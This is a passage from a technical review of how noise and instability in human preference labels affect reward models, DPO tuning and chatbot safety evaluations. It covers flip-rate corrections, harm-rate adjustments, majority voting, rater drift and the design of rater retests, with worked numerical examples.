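*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports an early set of controlled experiments. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its choices as correct. A 770-million-parameter language model generated pairs of summaries or chatbot replies, the reward model chose the better one in each pair, and the researchers introduced errors into 5% to 50% of those choices. They tuned the language model on the result, then counted how often the reward model scored its answers after tuning above its answers before tuning.

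Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of errors reduced this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still helped at 45% but did harm at 50%, when the choices were random. The rule for the number of labels explains the shape of this curve, because the multiplier is 6 at a flip rate of 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

Xu and colleagues cite this work for the claim that 10% more flips can reduce performance by 30%, but this is true only near the top of the range. The hate speech retest in Section 3 implied an average flip rate of about 15% to 25%. If preference judgments are similar, random flips should reduce performance only moderately.

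Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of error: uniform random flips, flips concentrated on close pairs, and random errors in the scores themselves. At the same overall error rate, all three did about the same harm. This seems to contradict the idea that flips on close pairs do less damage, but the settings used for those flips partly explain the result. A rater who followed the Bradley-Terry model, using the large model's scores, would already choose the lower-scoring answer in a little over 20% of the summary pairs and nearly 30% of the chatbot pairs. To reach higher error rates, the researchers had to make raters more erratic than Bradley-Terry predicts, which spread the flips to clearer pairs.

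The kind of noise did matter when the researchers tried to clean the data. Dropping pairs with confidence below 80% removed more than half of the data but improved results for both kinds of error that mostly affect close pairs. It did not help with uniform flips, which are equally common among close and clear pairs. The filter relied on the same large model that defined the correct choices, an advantage no developer has in practice.

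More recently, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded human judgments. Replacing half of the training labels with arbitrary ones reduced accuracy on the RewardBench test from 84.3% to 75.7%. On a two-option scale, this would reverse about a quarter of the labels, which is the highest average flip rate possible if raters agree with themselves 75% of the time. Systematic shifts in the labels had little effect, with accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. The paper treats these shifts as calibration errors, such as scoring too generously. A shift towards a particular style of answer could be more harmful.

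### Injected noise and real disagreement

According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), a standard way to simulate noise is to reverse a fixed proportion of pairs at random. Real reversals are spread less evenly over pairs and raters.

Published noise rates for real datasets often measure something other than how often raters contradict themselves. Gao and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy, but they count as noise any choice that differs from a reference, such as an expert's judgment. This includes choices that reflect lasting differences of opinion, which a rater would make again on a retest.

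Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software to flag doubtful labels in five datasets. The share flagged ranged from 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.8% in SHP, and was 39.0% in HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF share may be high partly because of how the researchers prepared the data. They counted 321,600 samples, about twice the dataset's number of pairs, which suggests that the software examined each answer separately. A good answer can lose to a better one, so some of the flagged labels are probably correct.

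*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports an even higher rate for a simulated robot hand, where people's choices between recordings contradicted the task's official reward 55% to 60% of the time. Random flips alone should not push disagreement above 50%. People were probably judging by something the reward did not measure, and they might have made the same choices again on a retest.

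None of these experiments trained a reward model on choices that the same raters had made twice. Among the retests described earlier, Markiewicz and colleagues came closest. They gave language models either early or late labels as examples and found little difference in performance. Keswani and colleagues found that models predicted unstable people's choices less accurately, but that result compares different people. The claim that real self-disagreement harms a reward model is therefore an inference from theory and simulated errors.

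### Correcting the loss

Chowdhury and colleagues developed a correction for random flips in direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, which has no separate reward model, an answer's score depends on how much more likely the tuned chatbot is to produce it than the starting model was, and training uses the same loss as before. Robust DPO replaces it with:

corrected loss = [(1 − f) × loss for recorded choice − f × loss for reversed choice] / (1 − 2f)

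With f = 0.146, this is 1.21 times the ordinary loss minus 0.21 times the loss for the opposite choice. The subtraction cancels the effect of flips on average. The recorded choice is correct with probability 1 − f and reversed with probability f, so the true choice's loss has an average weight of [(1 − f)² − f²] / (1 − 2f) = 1, and the opposite choice's loss has an average weight of zero. The same correction works for an ordinary reward model.

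An older method, conservative DPO, adds the loss for the opposite choice instead of subtracting it. This discourages overconfidence but further shrinks the gaps that flips have already reduced. For a pair on which everyone prefers A, flips reduce the gap to 1.76, and conservative DPO reduces it to 1.10.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested these methods by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from preferences with 40% of the choices flipped. The average positivity score was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, which matched ordinary DPO trained on clean data. When the researchers trained a separate reward model, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. Robust DPO had an advantage because the researchers had introduced the flips themselves and could supply the true flip rate.

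The researchers who tested robust DPO did not know the flip rate for a real set of chatbot preferences from Anthropic, so they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1, which worked best on test pairs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, robust DPO improved the win rate by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO. The best-performing value may not be the raters' true flip rate, since it can also compensate for other features of the training.

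Other methods allow the flip rate to vary. Xu and colleagues estimate one for each pair from answer length, how predictable the text is, and the scores of the two answers. They then put the formula for the recorded share directly into the loss:

loss = −log[p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f]

Here, p is the model's predicted probability of the recorded choice. If the estimated f exceeds 0.5, training treats the recorded choice as reversed. The table shows how often 1-billion-parameter models identified the better answer in clean test pairs.

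| Dataset and share of flipped pairs | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Separate flip rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UltraFeedback, 0%** | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| **UltraFeedback, 20%** | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| **UltraFeedback, 40%** | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| **HH_Golden, 0%** | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| **HH_Golden, 20%** | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| **HH_Golden, 40%** | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

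The errors in this experiment were deterministic. A program calculated a flip probability from features of each pair and reversed every pair with a probability above 0.8. A rater who behaved this way would agree with themselves perfectly, because they would reverse the same pairs every time. The results show that a model can learn to undo a predictable bias, especially when its estimates use answer length, which probably helped determine the flips. They provide little evidence about whether a model can correct unstable judgments.

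Robust DPO's poor performance at 40% is also less surprising in this light, because the method assumes that every pair is equally likely to flip. Setting the flip rate f high would magnify any mismatch between that assumption and the data, because the weights on the two losses become large (3 and −2 when f is 0.4).

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate separate flip rates using a small set of trusted labels, equal to 5% of the training data. They note that noisy labels alone are generally not enough to identify a flip rate for each item. Their method scores single answers instead of pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with simulated errors, the reward model explained 65% of the variance without correction, 69% with a single flip rate and 80% with separate rates. A chatbot tuned with the best reward model also scored higher on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful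 requests (0.79, compared with 0.67 without correction).

Pan and colleagues suggest repeated annotation as one source of trusted labels, although they took theirs from the original dataset. Some robust methods avoid estimating a flip rate but have another setting to choose. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), that setting controls how much each pair counts and may need tuning for each new dataset.

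### Taking the flip rate from a retest

Retesting a random sample of preference pairs could replace this guesswork with a measurement. Self-agreement would give a range for the flip rate. For example, 75% self-agreement would put the flip rate between 0.146 and 0.25.

But using a flip rate from that range directly in robust DPO could count the same randomness twice. Suppose the true gap between two answers is 1.76, so raters choose the worse one 14.6% of the time because it is a fairly close call. The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for those choices, but if the developer sets f to 0.146, the correction treats them all as mistakes and pushes the estimated gap towards infinity.

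The correction should therefore use the flip rate on clear pairs, where nearly everyone prefers the same answer. For the easy kidney pairs, this rate was no more than 1%, which gives weights of 1.01 and −0.01 and changes almost nothing. With careful raters, most self-disagreement may need no correction. A less careful group could have a much higher rate on clear pairs. The developer could also estimate a rate for each rater and apply a larger correction to the choices of careless raters.

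### Preferences that drift

Correcting for random flips assumes that raters' underlying preferences stay the same. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, instead let the scores in the Bradley-Terry model change over time. Their version of DPO aims to learn current preferences by giving less weight to older choices:

weight of a choice = γ^(age of the choice)

With γ = 0.95, a choice loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. If the developer collected choices evenly over 100 steps and preferences did not change, the weighted data would be only about as informative as 39 steps of equally weighted data.

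The researchers simulated a sudden change by labelling earlier pairs with one automated reward model and later pairs with another. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the labelled pairs. Discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points when the two reward models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late. Discounting made no real difference when they disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, or when there was no switch. The researchers also simulated gradual change by shifting opinions from those of Americans to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. In that simulation, accuracy was above 60% with discounting and about 55% without it.

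These simulated changes are much larger than anything in the retests. In the moral choice experiments, most reversals over days or weeks looked like variation around a fairly stable view, so a developer who discounted old choices would lose useful data. Discounting makes more sense for a dataset collected over years, or after a change in the labelling policy.

### Shifts that many raters share

Many raters' judgments could also shift in the same direction because of their working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that prolonged distress, for example from reading violent or abusive material, makes raters favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Chatbots trained on those choices might respond to people in distress with too much reassurance and too little practical help.

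They suppose that raters make 20% of choices under strain and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. That answer then gains 3 points across all choices, so its share in an evenly balanced pair rises from 50% to 53%, a score gap of 0.12. Tuning can magnify this gap. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the value Son and colleagues used, the validating answer's relative odds would be 3.3 times as high.

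Unlike random flips, such a shift can reverse the order of two answers. For example, an answer that 49% of unstrained raters prefer would end up with 52%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift, and the average would still be less precise than it appears, because people who work together are not independent. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

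Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested the proposal, and their figures are illustrative. Their evidence that labelling work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers. One of their five predictions is that raters will prefer validating answers more strongly as they see more distressing material. Testing this requires companies' private records. Outsiders could test whether chatbots are especially validating when a user describes a loss or a crisis, but a company might have designed its chatbot to respond that way.

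Comparing the same raters' choices before and after a period of distressing work could provide more direct evidence. If they were under similar strain both times, they could repeat every choice and the shift would go unnoticed.

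## What unstable judgments do to safety evaluations

Random flips in raters' judgments weaken a reward model's preferences but seldom reverse them. They can distort a safety evaluation more, because serious harms are usually rare in a chatbot's answers. Raters therefore have far more chances to flag an acceptable answer by mistake than to miss a harmful one, and the two kinds of error don't cancel out.

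Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, and raters mislabel 5% of the answers of each kind.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful answers** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Acceptable answers** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The reported harm rate is 5.9%, almost six times the true rate of 1%, and only 16% of the answers labelled harmful are actually harmful. For a second chatbot that is twice as harmful, the reported rate is 6.8%, only about 15% higher. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need about 11,500 answers from each chatbot, compared with about 2,300 if the labels were perfect.

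A 5% error rate is probably too pessimistic for everyday conversations, since most are easy to judge. If raters wrongly flagged only 0.5% of acceptable answers, they would flag 1.4% of all answers from the first chatbot and 2.4% from the second. The distortion is greatest when harmful answers are rare but many acceptable ones are borderline, which may be the case when a developer tests a generally safe chatbot with provocative questions.

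### Correcting the reported rate

If e is the error rate, raters correctly flag a share 1 − e of the harmful answers and wrongly flag a share e of the others:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − e) + (1 − true rate) × e = e + true rate × (1 − 2e)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

For the first chatbot, this is (0.059 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.01, as it should be.

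The two error rates often differ. The correction then uses the raters' sensitivity, which is the share of harmful answers they label harmful, and their false-positive rate, which is the share of acceptable answers they label harmful:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests, and researchers now apply it to AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that imperfect labels inflate low rates and deflate high ones. For example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a true harm rate of 1% appears as 1.8%, while a true rate of 10% appears as 8.9%.

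The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. The table shows how the corrected value of the observed 5.9% changes if the developer's estimate of e is slightly wrong.

| Assumed error rate | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2.1% |
| 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 5.5% | 0.4% |
| 6% | Below zero |

Estimating a 5% false-positive rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 answers that the developer already knows to be acceptable. Labelling more of the chatbot's other answers cannot replace these. Choi, Kuai and colleagues derive the uncertainty of the corrected rate in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) and find that a larger sample of outputs does not reduce the uncertainty about the human error rates.

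*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI systems that review scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to sort pairs of items from different reviews into similar and not similar. The model wrongly called three of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a true false-positive rate between about 1% and 9%. That uncertainty matters little when measuring something common, but it would obscure a harm rate of 1%.

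A judge with low sensitivity may report no problems, and the correction cannot recover a true rate from zero reports. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the automated judge recognised only about a fifth of the known problem patterns and reported no problems in one batch. The paper concludes that a reported rate near zero is uninformative. The 20% refers to kinds of problem, not to individual turns in a conversation, so it can't be used to set an upper limit on the true rate. If each harmful answer had a known 20% chance of detection, the paper's conclusion would be too strong, because zero reports in 1,000 answers would put the true rate below about 1.5%.

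### What repeated labels can recover

Lee and colleagues correct an AI judge's errors by treating human labels as the truth. Choi and colleagues also correct for human errors. They conclude that if nobody knows how reliable the raters are, one label per output is generally not enough to recover the true rate. The developer then needs repeated labels, settled reference labels or further assumptions.

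A single retest is enough to estimate the harm rate if the two error rates are equal, because self-agreement then gives the flip rate. If the error rates may differ, quite different harm rates can produce the same retest results. In both columns below, raters flag 5.9% of answers in each round and 1.15% in both rounds.

| | Equal error rates | Raters miss half of the harms |
|---|---|---|
| **True harm rate** | 1.0% | 4.0% |
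| **Sensitivity** | 95% | 50% |
| **False-positive rate** | 5% | 4.1% |
| **Flagged in both of two rounds** | 1.15% | 1.15% |
| **Flagged in all of three rounds** | 0.87% | 0.50% |

A third round separates the two cases if errors are independent and equally likely for every answer of the same kind. In practice, error rates vary among such answers, and if raters keep flagging a few acceptable but borderline ones, those will look harmful in this calculation. Repetition also cannot show that raters consistently misread the policy, so the developer still needs some answers for which the people who wrote the policy have decided the correct labels.

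### The disagreement deconvolution

Raters may also disagree because they hold different views, and in some evaluations the developer wants to measure those views. Gordon and colleagues designed the disagreement deconvolution to estimate how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions after discounting cases where people change their own answers on repeated judgments.

They applied it to Jigsaw's dataset of 1.8 million online comments, each labeled for toxicity by four to ten people. They used the dataset's 100,696 repeated labels to estimate a flip rate for each of 20 groups of comments, sorted by the share of raters who called them toxic. In the group where that share was between 55% and 60%, raters changed 29.1% of their repeated labels, which implies a flip rate of 17.6%.

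The next step estimates how many people hold each view of a comment. Suppose six of ten raters call it toxic. The formula for correcting a harm rate also works for a single comment:

share whose dominant label is "toxic" = (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

The estimated split therefore moves from 60/40 to 65/35. If the flip rate is higher than the minority's share, the method treats the minority labels as flips and the group as unanimous. Gordon and colleagues then draw ten labels for each comment from the adjusted split and score the classifier's decision against all ten. A classifier that calls this comment toxic is right for about 65% of people.

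For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues estimate flip rates with singular value decomposition, which predicts a rater's label from patterns among similar raters. They treat its error rate as the flip rate, so an unusual but settled opinion counts as a flip. In a dataset of adult content that did have repeated labels, this technique gave an average flip rate of 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from the repeated labels.

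### From 0.95 to 0.73

Their main results use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Gordon and colleagues report that their method lowers performance on toxicity detection from 0.95 to 0.73, but the two scores belong to different classifiers. The best published model scored 0.95 against majority labels, while 0.73 is the adjusted score of a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label. They also scored one real model with and without the adjustment, which lowered its AUC from 0.973 to 0.726.

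The imaginary classifier makes it possible to separate the causes of the drop.

| Labels used for scoring | AUC |
|---|---|
| Majority label for each comment | 1.0 |
| Estimated dominant labels | 0.734 |
| Every individual label, including flips | 0.697 |

Scoring against individual labels lowers AUC by 0.303. Removing flips, where people disagree with their own earlier labels, restores 0.037 of that, so self-disagreement accounts for about 12% of the drop and lasting differences between people account for the other 88%. Estimating flip rates with singular value decomposition instead gives an adjusted AUC of 0.806 and raises the share due to self-disagreement to 36%.

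The 12% estimate is probably too low, because raters' memory of their earlier labels and uneven difficulty within a group make the formula underestimate flip rates. Even so, most of the disagreement seems to come from differences between raters, so better-rested or more careful raters would not remove it.

Gordon and colleagues describe the adjusted scores as the highest any classifier could reach. This is not quite right for AUC, because their hypothetical classifier gives only yes-or-no answers. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would score higher.

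The method was checked on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, with the person's most frequent label treated as the dominant one. On average, the estimated flip rate was 11.2%, close to the observed 10.1%. The most frequent of three labels is sometimes itself a flip, and allowing for this raises the observed rate to about 11.4%, which is even closer to the estimate. The method was much less successful at removing the effect of flips from the final score. Its adjustment moved AUC only 35.5% of the way from its unadjusted value to the value for the dominant labels, and accuracy only 27.4% of the way.

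### What a majority vote repairs

A simpler remedy is to collect several labels per answer and take the majority. If raters share the same dominant label and flip independently, a three-person vote is wrong when two or three of them flip:

error of the vote = 3f²(1 − f) + f³

If all answers are equally unstable, 75% self-agreement corresponds to a flip rate of 0.146, which makes this about 6%. Adding raters reduces it further.

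| Raters per answer | Wrong votes | Reported rate, 1% true harm | Reported rate, 2% true harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

Even with nine raters voting, a true harm rate of 1% would be measured as about 1.5%. The table also shows the best case for voting. If the 75% self-agreement comes from a mix of clear cases and cases that raters answer at random, the majority vote on the second group will also be random, however many raters take part. The 22 raters in the hate speech experiment reversed their majority verdict on more than a tenth of comments, probably for a related reason.

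Voting can also hide subtle harms. Suppose an answer contains a dangerous drug interaction that each rater notices 40% of the time. A majority vote of three raters catches it 35% of the time, and a vote of nine only 27%, because larger votes more reliably recover the raters' most common label, which here is "acceptable". In such cases, the developer needs someone with the relevant expertise, or a rule that one well-explained objection triggers a review.

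### When the raters change between rounds

A vote among raters averages out errors they make independently. But if they all become stricter after a new training session or a widely reported incident, their errors shift in the same direction, shifting the result of the vote.

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in March, when the true harm rate is 1% and raters wrongly flag 5% of acceptable answers. By June, a new version has halved the harm rate to 0.5%, but the raters now wrongly flag 7% of acceptable answers. In both months, they correctly flag 95% of harmful answers.

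| | Labelled in March | Labelled in June |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version (1% harmful)** | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| **New version (0.5% harmful)** | Not yet available | 7.4% |

A developer who compares June's 7.4% with March's 5.9% will wrongly conclude that the new version is more harmful. Correcting June's figure with March's error rates gives a harm rate of 2.7%, which looks more precise, but the chatbot's true rate is 0.5%.

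To check whether the raters' standard has changed, the developer mixes some of March's answers, unmarked, into the June batch and has the June raters label everything. They flag 7.9% of the old answers, which shows that the standard has shifted, and 7.4% of the new ones, which suggests an improvement. Relabelling about 2,200 old answers would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point rise in false positives, but confirming a half-point difference between versions would take far more labels.

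If different people label the two batches, interleaving still makes the comparison fair, but it cannot show whether the original raters changed their standards or the new raters had different ones from the start. Finding that out requires the original raters to judge again some answers they have already judged.

A judge's error rates can differ between the models being compared, and interleaving does not solve this problem either. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used AI judges to compare two language models on exam questions and corrected both models' scores with error rates measured on only one model's answers. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, and the shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Human raters' error rates could also differ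 between chatbot versions if the new version's harmful answers are more polished and harder to spot. The developer would then need to measure error rates separately for each version.

### Clinicians who rate suicide risk

VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, shows how a careful project currently handles these problems. Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked it against the ratings of six licensed clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026). Three clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. They could rate each aspect of the chatbot's behaviour as good practice, as flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone, or as having "high potential for harm", or mark it as irrelevant if the user showed no sign of risk.

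To watch for drift, Bentley and colleagues calculated agreement between clinicians after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 for the first batch, 0.78 for the first two combined and 0.77 for all three. The researchers conclude that agreement did not change meaningfully, but say it is unknown whether the clinicians would have drifted more without the check-ins.

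These checks could show whether the clinicians' ratings diverged, but not whether all the clinicians became stricter or more lenient together. The feedback might even have encouraged such a shift. Each batch also came from a different chatbot, so a small fall in agreement could be due to differences in the conversations rather than changes in how the clinicians judged them. Asking the same clinicians to rate ten conversations from the first batch again at the end would have provided some direct evidence of a shift. The main results include no such retest, although the researchers ran each of four AI judges five times and found agreement between runs of 0.92 to 0.98.

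Clinician consistency also affects how accurate the AI judges appear. The judges identified between 77% and 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus marked as "high potential for harm", and Bentley and colleagues think the judges could miss fewer harms. Some of those misses may be errors in the consensus. All three clinicians agreed on 74.7% of ratings. If every disagreement came from random flips, equally likely on every item, each clinician would have a flip rate of about 9% and the consensus would be wrong about 2.4% of the time. A judge that always gave the clinicians' dominant label would then match only about 92% of the consensus "high potential for harm" ratings. On these assumptions, flips could account for roughly a third to a half of the judges' apparent misses. A retest would show how much of the clinicians' disagreement comes from flips.

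### How many answers and how many raters

Bentley and colleagues used three raters per conversation, which is typical, but researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have recently argued that this is often too few. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that for many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item could not reliably show which of two models was better. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) reported the more encouraging result that, for every dataset tested, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, usually with more than ten raters per item.

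The best split between more items and more raters per item depends on what the developer wants to know. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items for measuring how well a model matches the majority label, and more raters per item for capturing the range of opinion. This fits an earlier result in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), where rankings of systems were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two ratings each.

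A harm rate is an average over answers, so this advice seems to favour labelling as many answers as possible once each, but rare harms can be an exception. If the true harm rate is 1% and raters err independently 5% of the time, the corrected rate has about a quarter less variance when three raters vote on each of 1,000 answers than when one rater labels each of 3,000. Voting removes enough false alarms to more than make up for the smaller sample.

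The budget of 1,000 ratings is also too small for most comparisons of harm rates. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) lists the smallest sufficient budgets for simulations in which one model matches the human ratings and the other has a 30% distortion. A change in the harm rate from 1% to 2% is a far smaller difference.

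Required budgets rise further when researchers take into account that the same people rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated thousands of evaluations by drawing items and raters at random from real datasets. One dataset, DICES, contains 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people all rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings and a 30% distortion, the p-value for a comparison of accuracy was 0.019 when the researchers drew raters separately for each conversation, and 0.045 when they kept each rater's judgments together. With a 20% distortion, even 50,000 ratings were not enough when they kept the judgments together. In a dataset of toxic comments, where the same people had labelled batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the smallest sufficient budget from 500 ratings to 2,500.

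These simulations vary the items, raters and batches, but not the occasion. A simple formula shows what that leaves out. If K raters each label the same N answers in one round, then:

variance of the reported harm rate ≈ V_answers / N + V_raters / K + V_rest / (N × K) + V_round

V_round is the variance of shifts that all raters share in a given round. It is not divided by N or K, so adding answers or raters doesn't reduce it. If these shifts have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the reported rates from two rounds will typically differ by about 1.4 points even if the chatbot has not changed.

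Pandita and Homan acknowledge that people sometimes change their judgments over time, but their simulators and planned work address only variation among items and raters. A developer who follows the current advice on sample size could therefore report a narrow margin of error for one round of ratings and get a result well outside it in the next.

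## Designing a retest and making judgments steadier

Suppose a developer has 20 raters label chatbot answers as harmful or acceptable for a safety project in March. Each rater labels 300 different answers, for a total of 6,000. To retest the raters, the developer gives each of them a batch of 60 answers two weeks later, with 45 new answers and 15 from that rater's own March work. The repeats total 300, which adds 5% to the March labelling.

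Some projects devote far more of their labeling to repeats. Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, asked six computer science students to judge whether posts on X repeated known misinformation about the war in Ukraine. Each student had ten hours, enough for about 600 labels, and 120 of those were repeats after a two-week break.

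### Which answers to repeat

Ten of each rater's 15 repeats should be drawn at random from that rater's March answers. These 200 random repeats give an estimate of self-agreement for the whole project. The other five should be borderline answers, which are the most likely to change.

The 200 random repeats and the 100 borderline repeats need separate self-agreement figures. Suppose a fifth of all answers are borderline, and raters repeat 95% of their labels on clear answers but only 70% on borderline ones. Self-agreement for the whole project is then 90%. Pooling the two groups would give 83%, which matches neither the project's rate nor the rate on borderline answers.

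The people who wrote the policy can mark the borderline answers before labelling starts. Choosing answers for the retest because they got surprising labels in March would make raters look less consistent than they are, as in the Estonian retest in Section 3.

When harmful answers are rare, a random sample will contain few of them. If raters flagged 5% of the March answers as harmful, only about ten of the 200 random repeats will be flagged answers. The developer can add more flagged answers to the retest and report how many the raters flag again.

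### Hiding the repeats

The developer can follow the basic procedure in Section 1 and scatter the repeats at random among the new answers. A two-week interval is a reasonable compromise, for the reasons in Section 3.

Raters should not know in advance that they will judge the same answers again. The students in the misinformation project knew, so they could have tried to remember their choices. In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) told people that a second session would follow three weeks later, but not that it would repeat the questions. A developer can do the same and explain the retest afterwards. Developers should pay raters for their time and never for matching their earlier labels, because that would reward memory.

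For preference pairs, the developer can swap the order of the two answers in half of the repeats. Lower self-agreement in the swapped half than in the unswapped half suggests that position affects judgments. The effect can be small. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), people rated the second of two chatbot answers about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

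Repeating all the judgments in one session can shift raters' standard. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, had people decide three times whether each of 80 pairs of photos showed the same person. When people did all three rounds in one session, they became more likely to answer "same". Their accuracy rose from 85.0% to 92.2% on matching pairs and fell from 78.7% to 69.5% on non-matching pairs, so overall accuracy changed little, from 81.8% to 80.8%. With a week between rounds, the shift was less than half as large. A developer would notice this kind of drift by counting changes in each direction, but would miss it by checking only overall accuracy.

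### Raters who don't come back

In the weekly version of the face experiment, 118 people gave usable data in the first week, 92 in the second and 83 in the third. At the dropout rate between the first two weeks, a developer would need to start with 26 online raters to have 20 at the retest. Employees will presumably drop out less.

Dropouts matter most if they differ from the people who return. Steegen and colleagues discarded the data of anyone who missed the second session. This is unavoidable when calculating self-agreement, but a developer can still compare the two groups' first-round labels. If the people who left worked faster, flagged more answers or failed more attention checks, the retest probably overstates self-agreement. For example, if 20 of 26 raters return and average 77% self-agreement, and the other six would have averaged 65%, the figure for all 26 would be about 74%.

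### How precise the result is

With 200 independent repeats and self-agreement of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 69% to 81%. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points takes about 800 repeats.

Repeats from the same rater are not fully independent, because some raters are steadier than others. If raters' true self-agreement has a standard deviation of s, and K raters supply 200 repeats in equal shares, then:

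variance of the estimate ≈ s² / K + (0.75 × 0.25 − s²) / 200

The table uses two values of s, which roughly match the four-task experiment and the hate speech experiment in Section 3.

| Raters supplying 200 repeats | Standard error if raters are similar (s = 3 points) | Standard error if raters vary widely (s = 15 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 points | 7.3 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 5.5 points |
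| 20 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 50 | 3.1 points | 3.6 points |

When raters vary widely, collecting 1,000 repeat judgments from the same five people instead of 200 lowers the standard error only from 7.3 to 6.8 points. Adding raters would help far more. Each rater should also rejudge a different set of answers, since a few unusually hard answers shown to everyone would distort the result.

A retest of this size can measure self-agreement for the project as a whole, but not for individual raters. With only ten random repeats per rater, the estimate for one rater has a standard error of almost 14 percentage points. The retest is also too small to test most remedies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in self-agreement from 75% to 80% after a change in the instructions, a developer needs about 1,100 repeats before the change and 1,100 after.

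### Circular choices

Developers can run Amidei's check for preference judgments, described in Section 1, without a waiting period. They count circles, in which a rater chooses A over B, B over C and then C over A.

The number of circles can be converted into an estimate of self-agreement if the rater has a stable ranking and flips every pair at the same rate, f. A circle appears if the rater flips only the choice between A and C, or flips both of the other choices but not that one. The probabilities add up to:

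f(1 − f)² + f²(1 − f) = f(1 − f)

The chance that a triple forms a circle, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, is exactly half the chance of a changed label on a retest. A rater with 75% self-agreement would produce circles in 12.5% of triples, and a rater who chooses at random would produce them in 25%. Because circles are fairly rare even for a poor rater, the check needs about 470 triples, or 1,400 comparisons, to match the precision of 200 repeats. However, all of these comparisons are new, so the developer can use them all for training.

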